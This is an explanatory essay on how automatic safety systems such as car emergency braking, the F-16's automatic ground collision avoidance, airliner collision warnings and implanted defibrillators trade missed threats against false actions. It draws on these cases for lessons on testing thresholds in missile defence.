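On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large manufacturers until 1 September 2031 to comply with FMVSS 127, two years longer than before, and small ones until 2032. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes a proposed rule, although its headline presents the extension as final. Until the agency adopts the rule, the legal deadline remains September 2029. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure to check that a car detects its own AEB faults.

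NHTSA's administrator said that automatic emergency braking had "not progressed as much as expected", according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown weaknesses at high speed and in low light.

Two years earlier, NHTSA had cited rapid progress as proof that 2029 was realistic. In tests at 70 km/h with a stationary target, 10% of 2023 models avoided the target on every run, compared with 56% of 2024 models. One car priced below the market average had passed nearly all of NHTSA's own tests without being designed to meet the rule. Both assessments can be right, because the earlier figures did not show that most cars could detect a pedestrian at night or brake early enough at 100 km/h. At that speed a car needs to start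 braking 1.5 seconds before reaching the target, compared with 1.1 seconds at 70 km/h.

Safety groups oppose the delay. IIHS (2024), a statement from an insurer-funded American research institute, had already called the original five years unnecessarily long. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argued that performance varies so much between models that buyers need a minimum standard. The Alliance welcomed the proposal but still wants substantial changes. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency is now asking for data on whether unexpected braking is a significant safety risk, evidence that both sides lacked in 2024.

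### How many crashes AEB prevents

In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without optional AEB. Cars with a warning and AEB had 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and 56% fewer such crashes with injuries. A warning alone reduced the crashes by 27%. Braking therefore appears to add a good deal to the warning, though buyers of optional safety equipment may also drive more carefully.

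The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, reported a similar result in January 2025. It found that AEB with a warning reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49% in cars of model years 2015 to 2023. The systems improved slowly, from a 46% reduction in the oldest cars to 52% in the newest.

PARTS compared the number of times cars hit the vehicle ahead with the number of times another vehicle hit them from behind. AEB should prevent the first kind of crash and leave the second unchanged, so PARTS could use the second to measure the cars' exposure to traffic without knowing how far each had been driven.

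If false braking, the error that carmakers warn about, causes other drivers to run into cars with AEB, the second number rises and this method overstates AEB's effectiveness. If such crashes rose by 5%, for example, a true reduction of 46% would appear as 49%. The bias is too small to explain away the benefit, but it partly hides the harm from false braking.

The evidence that automatic braking protects pedestrians is weaker. PARTS found a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. An earlier IIHS study put the reduction in pedestrian crashes at about 27%, but found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or higher, or while the car was turning. Most American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the average reduction across all crashes overstates the protection in the conditions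 where pedestrians are most likely to die.

### Complaints, investigations and recalls

Nobody has a reliable count of false braking, because a car that brakes for a shadow and then drives on usually leaves no public record, such as the police report that a crash produces. NHTSA relies on complaints, which only some owners file.

Very few of the objects that AEB assesses also turn out to be real emergencies. Suppose a car travels 20,000 km a year and its sensors assess 100 objects per kilometre, or 2 million objects a year. To brake falsely only once in ten years, the system can make only one such error in 20 million objects. Even then, most owners would experience false braking during the life of the car, and many might never need AEB to prevent a crash.

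In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 owners complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. It widened the investigation to nearly 3 million cars in 2024. The 278 complaints amount to about one for every 6,100 cars in the original investigation. This is a lower limit on the share of cars affected, though some drivers may have missed what the car had reacted to.

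NHTSA also began investigating about 416,000 Teslas that month, after 354 complaints of sudden braking. Many of these drivers were using cruise control or Tesla's Autopilot, which brake to keep a distance from the car ahead as well as to avoid a crash, so not all of these cases can be counted as AEB errors. The danger to the driver behind is the same whichever system brakes.

Some faults are easy to trace. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update had caused false warnings and braking, and it corrected the fault with another update. NHTSA cites recalls like this as evidence that its approach works. But a recall depends on finding a defect, so it does not help when a system works as designed and sometimes misjudges an ambiguous scene.

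False braking is particularly dangerous in a heavy truck because the truck can stop across a fast lane. According to Land Line, NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023 after 18 complaints, some about trucks that stopped completely in traffic. Truckers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend triggered the brakes.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

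At about 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a test driver at the wheel, and it was doing about 44 mph (71 km/h). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report:

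| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified it as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified it as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified it as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer clear and began a one-second pause |
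| 0.2 | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Returned control to the driver, who had taken the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The sensors had detected her more than 100 m away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk.

Each time the software reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions. A few seconds of position data would have shown an object moving steadily across the road, whatever it was. For several labels, the software instead assumed that the object was standing still or staying in its own lane. In the terms of Wald's sequential test, each reclassification reset the running total to its starting value.

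#### A one-second pause

Uber had added a one-second pause, called action suppression, because the experimental system raised false alarms that could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the pause, the car held back its planned braking while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the driver took over. At 44 mph, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² has to start braking about 1.1 seconds before it would hit an obstacle in order to stop in time, and the pause used up nearly all of that time.

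Uber limited the car's deceleration to 7 m/s² and also limited how quickly braking could build up. Without the pause, the car would have started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, but under these limits it would still have hit Herzberg at about 56 km/h. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit her at less than 30 km/h, a speed a pedestrian is far more likely to survive.

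When the pause ended, the software would brake the car if maximum braking could still prevent the collision. If not, it would only slow the car gradually and alert the driver. This reduced the harm from a false alarm, but it gave up the chance to make an unavoidable collision less severe by braking hard.

#### The driver and Volvo's own brakes

Uber's design relied on the driver to act when the software did not. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB concluded that even without the alert, an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked back at the road about a second before the crash and did not brake until after it.

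The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency about automation. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars a few months before the crash. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The Volvo had its own AEB, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere and the two systems might give the brakes conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its AEB switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the result is plausible at the speed the car was travelling.

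After the crash, Uber removed the pause, made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and left Volvo's AEB switched on during automated driving.

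## Automatic protection in aircraft and implanted defibrillators

Carmakers and NHTSA argued about false braking with hardly any data on how often it happens. Engineers and doctors have better measurements for three other systems that can also act too early or too late. One pulls a fighter aircraft out of a dive, another advises airline pilots to climb or descend, and the third is an implant that can shock a patient's heart back into a normal rhythm.

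### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted in a hard manoeuvre. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The U.S. Air Force first tried to prevent them by fitting six warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, as Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force's collision-avoidance programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots often found the warnings came too early and ignored them or switched them off.

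The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the computer finds the aircraft's position on the map and reduces the ground ahead to a profile of its highest points. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level, pulled up at 5 g and climbed away (Skoog, 2009, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*). If that path is about to touch the profile, the autopilot takes control, flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

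The trigger is the time left to start a recovery, because no single height suits every dive. An aircraft at speed *v* in a dive of angle γ, pulling up with a net acceleration *a*, loses roughly this much height:

height lost = *v*² × (1 − cos γ) / *a*

At 250 m/s, and with a net 4 g (a 5 g pull less 1 g for gravity), the results are:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Time to spare if the pull-up starts at 800 m |
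| --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 24 m | 18 s |
| 30° | 214 m | 4.7 s |
| 60° | 797 m | Almost none |

A system that took control at a fixed height of 800 m would barely save the aircraft in the steepest dive, and would act 18 seconds too early in the shallowest. The calculation leaves out the time needed to roll upright, which also varies. The F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude for its version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

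#### How late the computer can wait

Engineers measured how early an automatic recovery could start before pilots objected to it. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own limit and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the moment when a pilot would no longer resent an automatic recovery and the moment when the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground.

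Burns gave the pilots' limit as about 1.5 seconds. The system activates later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. If both figures count back from the same point, the computer acts 0.7 to 1.25 seconds after a competent pilot would have pulled up. By then, the pilot's failure to act is strong evidence that something is wrong. The F-16's computer can wait for this evidence and still avoid the ground. An emergency braking system that waits until the driver can no longer steer clear uses similar evidence, but at high speed it then brakes too late to avoid a collision.

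The designers ranked their priorities in an order that may look odd for a safety system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions.

According to Skoog, the first rule allows the system to manoeuvre only if this is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. The second rule reflects the failure of the warning systems. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents, but pilots can switch it off. If needless recoveries led them to do so on one flight in three, and accidents were equally likely on all flights, the system would prevent 65%.

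#### Override and the record so far

As the aircraft nears the point where Auto GCAS activates, two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other and a warning sounds. The pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog notes, or pull harder to add to the recovery. The first pilot it saved pulled 7 g and levelled out well above the height the system would have reached alone. But many of the pilots it protects could not use an override. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who was unconscious when the system recovered his F-16. The pilot's most important decision is therefore whether to leave the system on, and the pilot can make that decision calmly before the flight.

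Evidence on nuisance activations comes mainly from tests. By 2009, more than 40 evaluation pilots had flown over 2,500 automatic recoveries in a research F-16, and the system had prevented the loss of that aircraft in 1995. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Neither source gives a rate of needless activations in ordinary squadrons, where pilots have less experience with the system than the testers did. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, which would reduce the safety gain.

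Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, in a late 2024 version, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and nobody can prove what would have happened without it. Still, the counts are plausible because the computer acts so late that few pilots could have recovered unaided.

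Other air forces are still adding Auto GCAS. In January 2026 a Taiwanese pilot disappeared over the sea in an older, upgraded F-16, after reporting a software anomaly and flying in a way that suggested disorientation. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that Taiwan had 139 such aircraft without the system and promised to equip all of them by 2027. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported in December that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israel's F-16s.

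### Collision warnings in airliners

Another aircraft is harder to avoid than the ground because it moves, and its pilot may turn the same way. Airliners use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises the crew but leaves the flying to them. Like IFF, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. It first gives a traffic advisory so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft, and then, if necessary, a resolution advisory such as "Climb" or "Descend".

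The TCAS computer extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate the time to closest approach and how far apart they will be. If both are small, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and then accelerates at 0.25 g. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the computer chooses the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough. Two TCAS units also exchange messages so that they do not send both aircraft the same way.

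Suppose an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute comes 25 seconds before closest approach. With the assumed 5-second response, the aircraft gains about 460 feet (140 m). If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, it gains only about 335 feet.

The straight-line assumption causes many needless alerts. An aircraft climbing towards a planned level 1,000 feet below another appears to be on a collision course, because TCAS has no information about the level at which the pilot plans to stop climbing. In more than four years of American monitoring, 84% of resolution advisories occurred during four kinds of normal flying. Just over half of all advisories involved aircraft flying by sight with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet.

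Under the cost rule, crews should follow an advisory even if most advisories are needless, because a brief climb does far less harm than a collision. But false alarms reduce pilots' trust, as they do among weapons crews, and Kuchar and Drumm (2007) warn in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that pilots may then ignore alerts.

#### A table computed from costs

ACAS X, the intended successor to TCAS, replaces the fixed rules with a table that lists the best action for each situation. Its designers assign a large penalty to a near collision, a small one to an alert, and further penalties to reversing or strengthening an earlier advisory. They also estimate how likely each aircraft is to move in each direction over the next second. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision to calculate which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.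 There may be up to 10 million situations, but in 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X updates its estimate of the situation every second and looks up the best action.

A small example with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If the crew get no alert now, there is a 90% chance that the aircraft will separate without help and a 10% chance that they will still be converging ten seconds later. If they are still converging, the chance of a collision is 5% without an alert and 1% with one. The expected penalty at that point is 1 + 10 = 11 with an alert and 50 without, so the computer would alert. The expected penalty of waiting now is therefore 10% of 11, or 1.1. If an alert now would leave a 0.05% chance of collision, its expected penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and waiting is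 better. If the late alert left a 3% chance of collision instead of 1%, the expected penalty of waiting would be 3.1, and the computer should alert at once.

Kochenderfer and colleagues published a simplified version that shows the same effect. When two aircraft are at almost the same height, the table sometimes delays the alert until it is clearer which will end up above the other. It also gives no alert in the last 5 seconds, because this version assumes that pilots take exactly 5 seconds to respond. The actual design allows for many response times.

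The designers compared the two systems in simulations, partly by replaying recorded encounters:

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
| --- | --- |
| Risk of collision | −47% |
| All alerts | −40% |
| Alerts with a planned 500-foot separation | −56% |
| Alerts with a planned 1,000-foot separation | −78% |
| Alerts on parallel approaches | +38% |

The paper also gives the improvement in safety as 54%, but its risk ratios support the lower figure. In the simulations, a near collision was 9.0% as likely with TCAS as with no system, and 4.8% as likely with ACAS X, so TCAS already prevented about 91% of near collisions and ACAS X about 95%.

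ACAS X reduced both errors at once because it used a better model of how aircraft move, but its performance depends heavily on what that model includes. The increase on parallel approaches occurred because the designers had left these approaches out of the model, so the table treated aircraft landing side by side as more dangerous than they were. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, by Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, describes later changes to the cost function to make the advisories more acceptable to pilots. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2025), which helped to develop both systems, still described ACAS X as under test, and simulation cannot establish how airline crews will respond to it.

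#### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend instead, while the other crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

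The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so both descended. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed. They would presumably also have separated if both had followed the controller, who can't have wanted both to descend. An operator who vetoes a missile shot changes what one system does, but a pilot who rejects a TCAS advisory can also make the other aircraft's advisory unsafe.

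TCAS could still have prevented the accident by issuing a climb command to the crew that was following its instructions, but its logic did not allow that reversal. Engineers later added a rule for this situation. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that such repairs are not enough, because the original design was based on the assumption that pilots would respond in one particular way.

#### False alerts near Washington

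On 1 March 2025, a month after a mid-air collision killed 67 people near Reagan National Airport in Washington, crews approaching the airport received warnings about aircraft that were not there. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the alerts affected at least a dozen flights and that some crews abandoned their landings. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the alerts showed a threat from above and in some cases directed crews to descend (DroneXL, 2025).

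Cruz blamed the U.S. Navy and the Secret Service for testing counter-drone equipment in the radio band that TCAS uses, despite a warning from the FAA. The FAA's acting head confirmed his account at the hearing, according to FlightGlobal. The Secret Service denied testing such equipment that day, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. But House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA found the Secret Service had operated a counter-drone system outside agreed limits. Both statements could be true if the Secret Service did not consider this use a test.

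A higher threshold would probably not have solved the problem. If interference produces a convincing false track, further readings from the same receiver are likely to repeat the error, and a threshold high enough to reject the false track might also reject real aircraft. Keeping other transmitters out of the band would remove the cause, but TCAS's designers cannot enforce that themselves.

The pilots could check the advice by looking outside. Several were flying a visual approach, and one crew received its alert at about 1,200 feet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. An aircraft descending from there at 1,500 feet per minute would reach the ground in 48 seconds. A system that flew the manoeuvre automatically would have needed some way to recognise interference, or at least a firm minimum altitude for descents.

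### Defibrillators that wait longer

An implanted cardioverter-defibrillator monitors the heartbeat of a patient at risk of sudden death. It must detect dangerous fast rhythms that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The most dangerous, ventricular fibrillation, usually stops the circulation unless treated. The device can respond with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. It may also treat a rhythm that is fast but harmless, or one that would soon stop on its own. Doctors call this unnecessary treatment inappropriate therapy when the rhythm did not come from the ventricles.

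An implanted defibrillator's basic threshold is a heart rate and the time for which the heart must exceed it. A patient who faints cannot stop the treatment, and even a conscious patient has only seconds and no way to judge the rhythm. The doctor's settings alone therefore determine when the device acts. Doctors used to choose low rates and short delays because they thought every dangerous rhythm needed rapid treatment.

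#### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT, published in 2012, tested that belief by assigning 1,500 patients at random to three settings. Arthur Moss and his colleagues, who ran the trial, compared the rates of a first inappropriate therapy and of death from any cause, with the conventional group's rates set at 1:

| Setting | Heart rate (beats per minute) and delay before treatment | Inappropriate therapy | Death |
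| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 170–199: 2.5 s; 200 or more: 1 s | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | 200 or more: 2.5 s | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Delayed | 170–199: 60 s; 200–249: 12 s; 250 or more: 2.5 s | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Both new settings cut inappropriate therapy by more than three quarters. Patients in the high-rate group also died at less than half the rate of those in the conventional group. Deaths were lower in the delayed group too, but the difference was not quite statistically significant, so the evidence that this setting saves lives is weaker.

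This is partly because many of the slower ventricular rhythms stop without treatment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), appropriate therapy also became less frequent without more harm to patients, so some treatments doctors had counted as successes were unnecessary. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about counting lives saved, because a patient might have survived even if the device had not stopped the ventricular rhythm.

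The treatment may also do harm. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes how shocks can weaken the heart muscle, set off new rhythm disturbances or lead to blood clots. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, inappropriate shocks were associated with a doubled risk of death. This association alone is weak evidence that the shocks caused deaths, because a failing heart can cause both more shocks and an earlier death. Random assignment avoids this problem in the overall result of MADIT-RIT, but it does not identify which part of the treatment caused the harm. The American College of Cardiology suggested that the pacing bursts, as well as the shocks, might be harmful.

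In terms of the cost rule, doctors had overestimated how much immediate treatment reduced the risk and probably underestimated the harm of needless treatment. Waiting also helps distinguish dangerous rhythms from harmless ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 fast rhythms are dangerous and persist, while 60 of the 80 harmless ones stop within a minute. A device that acts at once treats all 100, and only 20% of those treatments are needed. If it waits a minute, it treats 40 and half are needed, but the 20 patients in danger also have to wait. The delay is tolerable only if their hearts still pump enough blood, which is why the delayed setting allows much less time at higher heart rates.

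#### Later trials and practice

The fall in deaths surprised many doctors, and the American College of Cardiology called the results "hypothesis generating". The number of deaths was small, and Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues later wrote in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that the cause of the fall remained incompletely evaluated. Stuart notes in *AHA* that the trial was paid for by Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators. However, the trial's result meant that the company's devices should act less often, which a manufacturer would not obviously want.

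The finding about needless treatment is much firmer because other studies agree. In PREPARE, an earlier study, 9% of patients with longer detection and less aggressive settings received a shock in the first year, compared with 17% of patients without those settings. ADVANCE III, a randomised trial, compared a device that needed 18 fast intervals out of 24 before treating with one that needed 30 out of 40. At 200 beats per minute, this raises the minimum wait from 5.4 to 9 seconds. Patients with the longer wait had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not faint more often, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*.

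Some doctors went further and set devices to act only above 220 beats per minute. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports that in a registry of more than 500 such patients, 3.5% a year received appropriate therapy and 2% received inappropriate therapy, and doctors attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no randomised comparison group. If those rates are comparable, more than a third of the therapy was inappropriate even at this threshold.

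A better sensor can reduce the need for a higher threshold. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* analysed patients with single-chamber and dual-chamber devices. In patients with single-chamber devices, which sense only the ventricle, counting only shocks triggered at 200 beats per minute or more, instead of 170, significantly reduced the share who had inappropriate shocks. The higher limit made no difference for dual-chamber devices, which also sense the atrium, where many harmless fast rhythms begin. However, the analysis was not part of the trial's original plan.

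In an editorial, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic drew a general principle from MADIT-RIT: "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms. Recommendations in Japan changed similarly. Doctors there had typically set the lower treatment zone to start at 150 to 170 beats per minute. After the trial, they were advised to start it at 170 or more and either wait 60 seconds before treating or only monitor the rhythm, according to *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*.

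An implanted defibrillator keeps its old threshold, despite new advice, until a doctor reprograms it. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, far more patients carry devices programmed before these trials than receive a new device each year.

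## Testing and regulating thresholds in military and civilian systems

Doctors raised the defibrillator's threshold after a randomised trial, and engineers improved collision warnings by replaying recorded encounters between aircraft. Nobody can assign missile batteries to different settings at random in a war, so the military can borrow only some of these methods. Six differences affect how to set and test a threshold:

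| | Air and missile defence | Cars, aircraft and implants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Can change a thousandfold within minutes | Often low, but fairly stable |
| Adversary | Adapts to the defence | Almost never present |
| Grading or undoing the action | Possible before launch, rarely afterwards | Usually possible |
| People harmed by a false action | Mostly outsiders, such as aircrew and passengers | Often the person the system protects |
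| Operating data | Few engagements, many of them secret | Large fleets, though few records of false actions |
| Control of the setting | Crews and commanders, even at sea | Mostly manufacturers, regulators and doctors |

### How far the comparison holds

Real threats can be rare for both military and civilian systems. A car's sensors assess millions of objects for each real emergency, a smaller share of threats than Patriot faced in Iraq in 2003. But the rate of road emergencies changes little from month to month, so one threshold can suit a car for years. No fixed threshold would suit an air defense battery, which can go from a quiet sky to a mass attack within minutes.

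An attacker may well have studied the software of a missile-defence battery, whereas a child who runs in front of a car has not studied the car's software. If the battery misses 1% of missiles in tests, all on one kind of approach, an attacker who discovers this can choose that approach every time, so the 1% is a poor forecast of the miss rate in the next attack. False engagements depend less on the enemy, because friendly pilots do not try to look hostile. Test results for false engagements should therefore stay valid for longer, unless the attacker learns to provoke false alarms.

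A car can brake gently before it brakes hard, and TCAS can advise a slow climb before a fast one. A missile launch has no milder form, and the crew may have only seconds to abort it. The crew can still respond gradually before launch by radioing a warning, turning the ship or preparing a launcher. Low thresholds make sense for these steps, as they do for gentle braking, provided that preparing a launcher can never fire it. In 2003, preparing a launcher did cause a Patriot system to fire, and it destroyed an F/A-18.

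A patient with a defibrillator is harmed by both missed arrhythmias and unnecessary shocks, so the MADIT-RIT trial could compare settings by counting deaths in each group. On a warship, missed threats kill the crew, while false engagements kill people outside the ship, such as the passengers of Flight 655, who had no say in the threshold. A crew that sets its own threshold therefore has a reason to set it too low, although the Stark's captain leaned toward not firing.

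False braking similarly endangers the people in the cars behind, and a regulator has to consider them as well as the people the braking protects. The closest military equivalent is a commander responsible for both the aircraft and the batteries, but even such a commander may not balance the interests of the aircrews and the people the batteries defend. When the Air Force took over Patriot's firing decisions in 2003, its own pilots were among those at risk, and its restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat.

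FMVSS 127 largely bars drivers from switching off emergency braking, which is sensible when the base rate is stable. An Aegis crew, however, need to rewrite their doctrine statements as the threat changes, so they may go into combat with a combination of settings that nobody has tested.

### Civilian methods worth copying

Replaying recorded data is the easiest civilian testing method to transfer to military systems. A navy could run recorded tracks through several proposed thresholds and compare the results, much as the designers of ACAS X did, without putting anyone at risk. Replay is less reliable when a new threshold would have changed what people did next, because the recording cannot show how a pilot would have responded to a warning the pilot never received.

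MADIT-RIT's lesson about waiting applies only when waiting does little harm, such as when a crew is watching an unidentified aircraft 40 miles away. It does not apply to a gun whose target will hit the ship in five seconds.

The F-16's automatic pull-up is based on the assumption that something is wrong if the pilot fails to act. That assumption does not justify letting a computer fire when a missile crew has not, because the crew may be incapacitated but may also have correctly decided that the track is an airliner.

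NHTSA's reliance on complaints and recalls would also work badly for weapons. It works for cars because most false braking injures nobody and a manufacturer can correct the fault after a few hundred reports. With a missile battery, the first reported error may be one that killed an aircrew. The method would suit weapons only if their crews reported near misses, including every time a system recommended firing at a friendly aircraft and someone stopped it.

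### Three million clean observations

Tests can estimate the rate of false engagements in advance, but very low rates require a huge number of trials. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of a false engagement each time it observes a friendly aircraft. If the observations are independent, the probability of *n* observations without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

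(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the upper bound is:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, testers need three million friendly observations without a false engagement to show with 95% confidence that a system makes less than one per million.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
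| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 41,000, the number of coalition sorties in 2003 | 73 per million |
| 3 million | 1 per million |

Even a system that meets the standard will often fail such a test. If its true rate is one false engagement per two million observations, it has a 22% chance of completing three million without one. If testers allow one false engagement, they need 4.7 million observations to support the same claim.

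Carmakers can collect this much evidence quickly. In the earlier illustration, a car assessed 2 million objects a year and was allowed to brake falsely for at most one in 20 million. Proving that rate takes 60 million observations without false braking, which a fleet of a million cars makes in about 16 minutes. But carmakers have difficulty confirming that no false braking occurred, because few drivers report it.

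Testers record every shot of a live-fire test in detail, but each shot uses up an interceptor and usually a target, so they can't afford many. These tests mainly measure whether the interceptor hits, so even a perfect score would not show that the system would not fire on friendly aircraft.

Militaries could gather more evidence without firing. If 50 ships each observed 500 friendly or civilian aircraft a day with their launchers disabled, they would make three million observations in 120 days. Their computers would log every track that met the conditions for automatic fire. Collecting enough observations is therefore a smaller obstacle than the possibility that peacetime flights may not resemble those in a war.

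Peacetime traffic contains hardly any damaged fighters flying home with broken transponders, the aircraft most at risk in the earlier example of a rule with several conditions. If they make up one wartime flight in 1,000 and cause every false engagement, a limit of one false engagement per million flights allows one per 1,000 damaged fighters. Testers could demonstrate that with 3,000 trials of this case without a false engagement, some flown and the rest simulated. This cuts the number of trials by a factor of 1,000, but only covers dangers that testers have thought of. A test plan built around damaged fighters would not have included the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

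Repeated looks at one aircraft add less evidence than the same number of looks at different aircraft. If a radar looks once a second and each aircraft stays in view for ten minutes, 5,000 flights produce three million looks. A broken transponder affects every look during its flight, so for this fault the sample is 5,000 flights and the upper bound is 0.06% per flight.

Adjustable settings multiply the testing required, because three parameters with ten values each give 1,000 combinations. Testers do not need to try them all if every added condition can only block shots. They can measure false engagements at the loosest setting that crews may use and missed threats at the strictest, because no other setting will produce more of either. This shortcut fails if one statement can override another, as in the earlier example of a missile flying along a civil airway.

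### Aegis tests on the public record

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) publishes little that would help outsiders judge the thresholds in Aegis. Its fiscal year 2025 report, *Aegis Modernization Program*, gives no rate of false engagements or missed threats. DOT&E classified its assessment of one recent software version's combat effectiveness. It did not yet have enough data to assess the effectiveness of the wider family of versions to which that one belongs, or of the newest version, Baseline 10.

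DOT&E's public findings on Aegis are mostly about reliability. It judged the version it had assessed "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. It also continued to find unstable software and unreliable hardware in the display system and the SPY-1 radar. The crew depend on that display to notice a mistake, so a fault in it can make an override less likely to succeed. Neither finding shows that Aegis fires at the wrong objects.

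In March 2025, Navy testers aboard the cruiser USS Chosin ran tracking exercises, some with the destroyer USS Mustin over a network that shares radar data. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network. Mechanical and electrical faults on the cruiser then cut the test period short, leaving fewer trials to analyze.

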